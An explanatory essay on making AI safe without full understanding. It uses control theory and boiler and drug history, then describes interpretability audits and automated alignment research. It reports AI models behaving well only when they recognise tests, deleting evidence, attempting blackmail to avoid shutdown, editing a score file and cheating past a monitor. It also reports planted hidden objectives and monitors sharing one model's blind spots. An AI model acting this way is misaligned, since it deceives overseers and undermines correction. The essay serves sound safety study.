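
Each step multiplies the error by 1 − a·g, whatever the value of d. With a = 0.5 and a room that starts 8 degrees too cold, the result depends on g as follows:

| g | Error multiplied by | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.375 |
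| 2 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

When g is 5, the heater is so strong that each correction overshoots by more than the last. When g is negative, the thermostat is connected to a cooler, so it makes a cold room colder.

The error shrinks whenever a·g is between 0 and 2, so you can choose a safe value of a if you know the sign of g and an upper limit on its size. If all you know is that g is positive and below 100, a = 0.01 will work, but it may be slow. If g is actually 0.5, halving the error would take about 140 steps, compared with three when a = 0.5. If you knew g exactly, you could set a = 1/g and remove the error in one step. If you also knew d, you could choose the right setting at the start and never make an error. Knowing more about the system therefore lets you make fewer errors, but you can reach the target without knowing much if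 you can tolerate errors along the way.

The rule does contain a very small internal model. Once the error is zero, the setting stays where it is, so the controller can keep supplying the heat needed to offset a constant d. Engineers call this controller an integrator. It can't completely remove the error caused by other kinds of disturbance. Suppose the weather warms the room by 1 degree at every step, with g and a both 0.5. Each correction removes a quarter of the error, so the room settles 4 degrees above the target, where the correction and the warming cancel. To do better, the controller would also have to follow the trend.

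A controller with no internal model does worse even in steady weather. If the setting were k times the current error, the error could settle only at (r − d)/(1 + g·k), which shrinks as k grows but doesn't reach zero. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that feedback alone can reduce the final error only by reacting very strongly, whereas feedback with an internal model can remove it with moderate reactions.

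There are also systems that no feedback rule can control without more knowledge. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied systems in which the next output is an unknown function of the present output, plus the controller's input and some bounded noise. A rule that keeps the output within limits for all such functions exists only if a measure of their steepness is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.9. For steeper functions, the output can grow faster than any controller can learn about it. Guo (2003) explains that feedback works because the system's behaviour during control reveals information the designer lacked beforehand.

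### Which conditions language models meet

The heater rule works without knowledge of the mechanism because you know which way the system responds, know a limit on how strongly it responds, can measure the error, and can survive the mistakes you make along the way. If you didn't know which way it responds, you could nudge the setting and watch the thermometer, but then you would rely even more on the measurement and on surviving a wrong move.

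Training a language model meets these conditions well. The slope of the loss gives the direction in which to move each weight, and developers keep the step size small so that the changes don't overshoot. In the simplest case, where the loss is ½c times the square of a weight's distance from its best value, each step multiplies that distance by 1 − (step size × c), just as each correction multiplies the error in the room by 1 − a·g. People can train networks they don't understand in large part because training meets these conditions. But the error that training reduces is the loss, and a low loss does not guarantee safe behaviour.

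Developers can also use this kind of feedback loop to correct many faults after training. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, people could see the flattery, OpenAI could change the training, and the damage was limited enough to allow another attempt. Engineers have made many other technologies safer by trial and correction. The sign of the response is less certain for AI models than in the heater example, since training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate, and experts failed to predict how far the effects of narrow harmful training would spread. But developers can retrain a copy and test it before release. If they guess the sign wrong but catch the side effect, they lose a training run and some time.

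Hidden misbehaviour breaks the condition that the error be measurable. Suppose the thermometer in the room always reads 3 degrees too high. When the reading matches the target, the measured error is zero, so the rule stops adjusting and leaves the room 3 degrees too cold. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them produces the same kind of false reading. Further training can make this worse. If developers penalise the bad behaviour they catch, the measured error falls whether the model stops misbehaving or gets better at hiding it.

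The internal model principle offers little help with an AI model that changes its behaviour in response to oversight, because the principle treats the outside world as unaffected by the controlled system. Wonham compares the outside world to an orchestra and the controlled system to an attentive but passive audience, with the orchestra playing on regardless of what the audience does.

Knowledge of a model's internals might restore the missing measurement. If researchers had a reliable internal sign of deception, they could use it to detect deception without being able to explain the rest of the network. They would have to check that the sign stayed reliable when they trained against it, since a model might learn to change the sign and keep deceiving. This is a reason to understand part of a model well enough to detect a fault, which is a much smaller task than explaining all of it.

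Irreversible harm is a different problem because even a perfect measurement may come too late to prevent it. In the first row of the table, the error shrinks steadily, but if any error above 5 degrees would destroy what is in the room, the contents are already lost at the first reading of 8. An AI that seizes power might leave no opportunity for a second correction. A developer who has published a model's weights can't recall every copy after finding a fault.

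Conant and Ashby thought regulation by error was "primitive and demonstrably inferior" for a related reason. A cow's skin senses cold air, and its body reacts before its blood cools. If the cow relied only on the part of its brain that responds to cold blood, its blood would have to cool before it produced more heat. Developers likewise have to act on the causes of an irreversible failure to prevent it, so they need to predict what those causes will lead to. In familiar conditions, past records may be enough for that, as they were for the Babylonian astronomers. The case for knowing the mechanism is therefore strongest when a failure would be irreversible and nothing comparable has happened before.

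## Making a technology safe before it is understood

Engineers have often had to manage dangerous machines that scientists could not yet explain. The engineering view of AI safety is strongest as an account of how they did it. They ran each machine well below the limits at which others had failed, tested it before use, added devices to contain failures, studied the accidents that happened anyway, and turned what they learned into compulsory rules. They welcomed explanations when these came, but more people would have died if they had waited for one before using these cruder methods.

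Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus draws nearly the opposite lesson from the steam boiler. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he says that after a fatal explosion in 1817 a parliamentary committee asked for theoretical research as well as practical fixes, and that engineers eventually needed new theory to design safe engines for more extreme conditions. He thinks AI is now in a similar position. The committee's report and later historians support only part of his account of the boiler's history.

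### The Norwich explosion

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. He opposed higher pressures as too dangerous, but soon after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines to get more power at less cost. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

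On Good Friday 1817, the boiler of a passenger steamboat blew up at Norwich, in the east of England, and killed eleven people. When the House of Commons discussed the accident in May, one member blamed the boiler's cast iron, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Two others said someone had overloaded the safety valve, which a weight holds shut until the steam is strong enough to lift it.

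A Commons committee questioned engineers, and Charles Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* printed a summary of their evidence. Bryan Donkin, who had gone to Norwich to find the cause, said that somebody had replaced one end of the cylindrical wrought-iron boiler with cast iron. Several witnesses distrusted cast iron because its strength varied and it burst into flying fragments, whereas wrought iron usually tore. Engineers from the Cornish mines, who worked with high-pressure steam, preferred cast iron because they could make it thicker.

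The witnesses also disagreed about testing. Andrew Vivian wanted to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to ten times what the engine needed. Timothy Bramah warned that too severe a test could strain the metal, so that it might later break at a much lower pressure. John Taylor described a boiler that had passed a test with unheated water at 100 pounds per square inch and then broke under less than 20 pounds of steam, because the fire had heated the iron unevenly.

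The committee made its recommendations without resolving these disputes. It said that passenger boats should have boilers of wrought iron or copper, and that an engineer should inspect and test each one. Every boiler should have two safety valves, one of them out of the engine-man's reach, with a penalty for anyone who added weight to either. The valves should open at no more than a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in its test, and no more than a sixth of the pressure the engineer calculated it could bear.

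These fractions allowed for ignorance, since an engineer could overestimate a boiler's strength severalfold without causing an explosion. The margins alone were not enough. The test limit would have let Taylor's boiler run at 33 pounds, although it broke below 20, but the rule on materials would have excluded it. None of the rules required a theory of steam, and each covered some cases that another missed.

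The committee's report contains no request for theoretical research, contrary to Hoogland's account. Its advice did not become law. Hansard records that the chairman introduced a bill in July and that the House put off further consideration for three months, which in effect ended it. In the same year, Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel on boiler explosions. The panel reached no definite conclusion about their cause, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, but it still recommended pressure tests and two safety valves, one of them locked. The state legislature let that advice lapse as well.

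### What made boilers safer

Under public pressure, manufacturers fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs that melted and released the steam if the boiler overheated, but explosions continued to increase. Leveson gives two main reasons. Engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and they had designed the devices for careful operators, while real operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. In the United States, the Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people.

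Bad theories made it harder to learn from the accidents. Edward Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* describes a belief that steam could split into hydrogen and oxygen and form an explosive mixture inside the boiler. In 1866 a jury accepted this explanation for an explosion in Leicester, though the boiler had apparently failed because its manhole weakened the shell. Anyone who believed the jury would have had little reason to strengthen other boilers of that design.

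Marten, the chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, collected records of 1,046 explosions and assigned a cause to 649. Worn or corroded metal caused 145, excess pressure 137, and faulty construction or neglected repairs 125. Another 119 boilers failed when their internal tubes collapsed, and 114 failed because of low water, deposits or bad positioning over the fire. The other nine had outside causes such as lightning. An inspector could look for most of these faults without knowing any thermodynamics.

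Inspectors did need to know what to look for, and experiments helped. Many boilers had a wide tube running through the water to carry the fire. Experiments showed that these tubes were weak when the surrounding pressure was high, and that rings around them could make them as strong as the boiler's shell. Yet some owners who had seen one boiler after another fail in this way had the wrong explanation for the failures and still thought the rings unnecessary.

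The US government also paid for apparatus for a six-year study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. According to Leveson, its researchers exposed errors in popular theories of steam, gave guidelines for boiler design, and urged Congress to regulate boilers. Congress eventually passed an effective steamboat law in 1852, which Leveson credits with reducing accidents. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric history, finds that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect and that a law of 1838 had none. But it also finds that safety per person-mile improved steadily from the beginning. The federal research may have contributed more to safety than the regulations did.

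This is good evidence for research into boilers, but weaker evidence for Hoogland's claim about theory. Thermodynamics developed between Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 and the formulation of its laws around 1850. It explained how efficient an engine could be, but it couldn't tell engineers whether a boiler plate had corroded. Hoogland also credits catastrophe theory with explaining when mechanical systems suddenly break, but mathematicians developed that theory only in the 1960s, when boilers had long been much safer. Leveson agrees with his broader point that safe high-pressure engines required deeper science than low-pressure ones. The science she means includes how steam behaves inside the boiler, which researchers worked out only well after 1850.

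Knowledge also did little good where nobody enforced its use. Britain began enforcing high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century. In 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, although engineers in both countries had access to the same physics. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference. Insurers and uniform codes later spread similar standards in the United States.

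Boilers became safer because people learned how they failed and enforced safety rules. This process took most of a century, and Marten's incomplete list already included 4,076 deaths. Society could survive that because each explosion was local and people could inspect the wreckage.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Randomised trials are a better method than waiting for accidents. Doctors give a treatment to some patients chosen by chance and a dummy treatment to the rest. If enough patients take part, a large difference between the groups must be due to the treatment, even if nobody knows how it works. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and controlled trials later confirmed its value, but researchers still debate how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, more than 70 years before John Vane showed that it blocks the production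 of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation.

Trials can also expose a plausible explanation that is wrong, or at least incomplete. Doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs made patients more likely to die, but doctors who relied on the explanation, or on measurements of the heartbeat, would have kept prescribing them.

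But a trial can reveal only the harms its designers look for, in the kinds of people who take part. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it for morning sickness. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to prevent patients from becoming pregnant. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it causes the defects until 2010. Regulators could thus control a known danger without understanding how the drug caused it, but this approach would not have helped anyone predict the danger in 1957.

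Trials are also more trustworthy for pills than for AI models, since a pill can't recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### The dispute about alchemy

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He acknowledged that alchemists had produced useful metals and dyes, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He gave the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Researchers repeated a standard explanation for its success without good evidence that it was true. Rahimi could accept this lack of understanding in photo-sharing software, but not in systems that affected health care and public debate. He wanted researchers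 to run simple experiments and prove simple theorems more often.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that he fundamentally disagreed. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before the theory of flight, and the computer before computer science. He thought understanding was worth pursuing, but he considered it dangerous to criticise a successful field for being ahead of its theory. He said the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite evidence that they worked.

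LeCun's examples are good evidence that people can build useful machines without a theory, but poor evidence about safety. Many boilers exploded while engineers were using steam engines but understood little about boilers. Rahimi's worry about higher stakes fits this history, but he asked for something closer to the Franklin Institute's experiments than to a grand theory. Leveson had similarly complained that software engineers kept inventing tools without checking whether the tools reduced errors or made programs safer. Researchers can do this kind of work, testing one explanation at a time, long before they understand the whole system.

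### The same methods applied to AI

AI developers already use versions of the committee's methods. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can carry out dangerous tasks and pay people to attack its safeguards. Developers also need to contain the tests, because in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. After release, developers watch for failures and correct them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that automates much of this work by retraining a model after someone has found a fault. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

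Safety margins are harder to reproduce in AI. A boiler is safer at 25 pounds of pressure than at 75, and a gauge measures the pressure. Nobody has a comparable single measure for a language model. Developers can limit which tools a model may use or how long it may work alone, but they cannot say that halving its permissions doubles the margin. Leveson advised fields without mature science to keep designs simple and add complexity slowly. She praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of simple code and criticised a British one with 100,000. A neural network with billions of weights is far from simple, though engineers can still keep the equipment around it simple.

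Developers therefore depend heavily on layers of safeguards. Suppose a model has three, each of which misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only one attack in a thousand. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, at least one in twenty will get through, 50 times as many. Software engineers made the mistake of assuming independence when they had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. They borrowed this method from hardware, where copies of a part fail at random. But programs fail because of design errors, and Leveson cites experiments that cast doubt on whether separate teams make these errors independently. AI safeguards have the same problem if developers build them from similar models. To show that the layers fail differently, a developer has to know something about how each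 one fails.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states which harms the system must not cause, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, so that reviewers can look for the weakest part. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using them in AI.

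Some safety cases require more understanding of the model than others, depending on what the developer claims. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished several kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, using mainly tests as evidence. It could also argue that outside controls would stop the model even if it tried to cause one. To argue that a capable model can be trusted without such controls, a developer would probably need evidence about its internals, since a scheming model could pass the tests.

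A safety case can also give false confidence. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed from the start that it was safe.

### Automated researchers and ten target failures

The best recent evidence that developers can fix AI models without explaining how they work is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed one of its own, wrote a short paper describing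 it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and all the agents could see the scores and build on one another's work.

Several rules made cheating harder. The agents could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code before each run. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

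For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. The best methods scored as follows:

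| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's group affect what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed personal information | 57% |
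| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave way to users' mistaken beliefs | 26% |

Taken alone, these scores could overstate the success, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, usually 150 or more. But the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly carried over to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

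Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

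In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on them closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72% of it.

The agents mostly succeeded by trying methods and keeping those that scored well. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. On some failures the agents switched to a different kind of training when it scored higher. They had to give a reason for trying each method before running it, but they did not have to show that the method worked for that reason.

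The agents did get some earlier understanding from published research. Many of the methods for jailbreaks changed a direction in the model's activations that interpretability researchers had linked to refusing requests. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of published work from the sycophancy experiment, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once. Without the survey, the agents also probably lost mostly a list of methods to try, rather than explanations of sycophancy.

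The agents could manage with so little explanation because the benchmarks showed whether they had succeeded. The variety of benchmarks also mattered, since improving the score on just one did not produce a general improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to measure, and that agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or rare. They also did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

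Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues think automation could be most dangerous in research that is hard to measure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI agents doing research under pressure to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. People could then combine many results that seem sound into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. The agents may also make correlated errors because they share weights and training data.

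Chen and colleagues' monitoring shows both problems on a small scale. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. The paper doesn't report any method from these attempts as a success. But the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final check for cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a trick that one copy of the model missed might well have got past the others.

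## Finding faults by reading a model's internals

Chen and colleagues' agents could repair a failure only if a benchmark measured it, so they would miss a fault that appears only when a model doesn't think it is being tested. Researchers can look for such a fault in the model's activations, as Anthropic did in 2025 before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other interpretability researchers have since treated that audit as a leading example of how their field can help with safety.

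### How to make a probe and a steering vector

To build a probe that shows whether a model represents the difference between a test and a real conversation, you would first record the model's activations at one layer on texts of each kind. You would then fit a formula that uses those activations to give tests high scores and conversations low ones, and check it on new texts, preferably from a different source.

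The usual formula multiplies each activation by a fitted number and adds up the results. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they average (3, 1) on tests and (1, 2) on conversations. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −1), which you can use as the fitted numbers in a simple probe. Tests then score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 on average and conversations score 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so you might set the threshold halfway between them, at 2.5. A new text with activations (4, 1) scores 7, so you would class it as a test.

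The pair (2, −1) is also a steering vector. If you subtract it from (4, 1), you get (2, 2), which scores only 2, and the model's later layers carry on as if the text looked less like a test. If the model now behaves differently, you have evidence that it uses this information, which a probe alone can't give you. (Developers can also steer a model to change how it behaves in everyday use, but an auditor steers it to expose a fault.)

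An auditor therefore runs the same scenarios with the vector, without it, and with a random vector of the same length. The random vector serves as a control, because steering hard enough in any direction can disrupt a model's processing, and that alone might cause misbehavior.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during tests that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, measured low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that these were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

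The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and compared the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. Some of the features that had strengthened most on test scenarios responded to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. The researchers chose four features from this comparison, added six more with related themes, and made another four vectors from pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence described the model as an AI undergoing testing and the second described it as an AI having a conversation.

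They subtracted these vectors one at a time while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to do wrong, such as destroying evidence of its own misconduct:

| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with a vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
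| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figures people usually quote from this audit, 0% and about 8%, are accurate but come only from the first row, and the 8% is for the most effective vectors. Most other vectors produced misaligned actions at a rate between 1% and 5%, or not at all. Ten random features of the same strength also produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the increase didn't just come from confusing the model.

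The model's recognition of the tests seems to explain only part of its 0% rate. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Suppressing the newer model's recognition of tests brought back, at best, most of the first figure but only a small part of the second. Anthropic concluded that this recognition accounts for some of the improvement over earlier models but not all of it. It is hard to estimate how much, because subtracting a vector may leave some recognition in place and because 100 scenarios give only a rough rate. Eight misaligned actions in 100 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

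In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been passing its company's techniques to students and has a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the vector for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't say it has recognised one. The researchers also ran longer conversations in which another AI model set up the situation. In one, the model kept a mine running at full output while toxic waste poisoned people downstream, after the researchers had suppressed its feature for fake content.

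When the model misbehaved with its recognition of tests suppressed, it was most often going along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be fairly innocent, but tests would still underestimate the harm the model might do in use.

### How much understanding the audit needed

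Making vectors from sentence pairs required almost no theory. The researchers wrote two sentences, subtracted the model's activations on one from its activations on the other, and tried the resulting vector at different strengths until the model's behaviour changed without its text becoming garbled. They did this without knowing how the model recognised a test or how that recognition led it to refuse, which Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't yet understand. Unlike the sentence pairs, the sparse autoencoder showed which features had changed during training without anyone having to guess them in advance.

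The missing explanation made the result harder to interpret. A vector that seems to represent testing might also represent ethical caution, and subtracting it would then make the model behave worse even if it had never suspected a test. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the sentences it used did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. Steering might also have slightly damaged the model's reasoning.

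The researchers therefore checked whether the four features from the training comparison mattered when nobody was steering the model. They collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention a test. The strength of the features predicted which of these replies were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

A crude tool was enough to show that the tests made the model look safer than it was, but not by how much. The audit produced rates from 0% to 9% on the same scenarios, and someone who understood the mechanism might be able to tell which was closest to the rate in real use.

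### The search for a planted objective

Nobody knows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations like these, so nobody can check the audit's result. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by deliberately training a fault into a model. They trained a language model to believe that reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training, have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

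Four teams who did not know about the objective then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that drew out signs of the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not find it.

The result shows that greater access helps, but not how much the model's internals contributed. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and anyone who could search that data might have found texts about the biases.

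In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They had AI agents investigate the same model, and gave some a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with the baseline methods, and could do so without the training data.

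The tool consists of two networks, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first network for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activations accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure its success as

share captured = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activations)

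A tool that always guessed the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can allow accurate rebuilding and still contain false sentences. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model was "thinking" to check the others.

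They therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then test in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it, as if the model had already decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and when they searched for it, they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. The descriptions had helped them find the cause of a fault that was already visible in the model's replies.

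### Whether readable features make better detectors

A plain probe can rely on coincidences in its training examples. If all the tests in the sample happened to be about office life, the probe might be detecting offices rather than tests. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would help by letting them build a probe from a few features with readable meanings, which ought to work better on unfamiliar data.

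Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted this but found that it was mostly false. Disappointing results, including this one and those on harmful intent, contributed to the team's later change of strategy.

Other tests have given similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether adding feature-based probes helped researchers who already had several kinds of plain probe. With plenty of balanced data, the addition made their results slightly worse. This can happen because researchers choose the probe that does best on one dataset and then use it on another, where a different probe might have done better.

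*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's internals show that it can answer a question from the information given. On familiar data, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and plain probes about 90%. On unfamiliar data, the results varied widely. A few features matched the plain probes, but an auditor would need a way to identify them in advance.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that plain probes can fail when familiar features occur in new combinations, because a network represents more features than it has activations to hold them. Suppose a feature for deception adds 2 to an activation and an unrelated feature subtracts 2 from it. If the two never occur together in the training examples, a probe can detect deception from that activation alone. When they do occur together, they cancel out and the probe misses the deception.

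### Reading words the model has not written

A probe needs labelled examples, and sparse and natural-language autoencoders need a lot of training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method that takes less work. Its "Jacobian lens" translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

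To build the lens, the researchers take one of the model's layers and calculate how a tiny change in each activation there would change the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. Apart from a rescaling step, they then read a list of activations h by computing

word scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores are the reading. The averaging is important because it picks out what the activations usually dispose the model to say, whatever the particular text.

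The model uses these representations. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It doesn't write the word "spider", but the lens shows that word partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently but almost entirely lost the ability to reason through several steps.

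Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments related to testing and pretence. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The 7% is close to the 8% in Anthropic's audit, but this may be a coincidence because the scenarios were different. Even so, two methods have now shown that the model's good behaviour in tests depends partly on recognising that it is being tested.

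The lens also gave distinctive readings for models with planted faults. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared for the model from Marks and colleagues' experiment, even when the prompt was a simple multiplication problem, but never for a version without the hidden objective. This is promising for screening, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

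The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was given an ordinary request to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But these words also appeared earlier in training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practiced cheating for reward. The lens may therefore partly detect that a model has learned about cheating, which is less alarming than an intention to cheat.

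In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The transcript contained the edit, so an auditor could have caught it without the lens. The lens helps more in judging whether the edit was an honest mistake.

Finding no faults with the lens does not show that a model is safe. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and some readings make no sense to the researchers. Claude can also do well-practised things, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, without using the representations that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour for the same reason.

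### Audits since Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic now regularly suppresses models' recognition of tests during its audits. It repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, and with Opus 4.6 it found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or checking whether a situation is a test might be part of how it spots misuse anywhere. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which was right.

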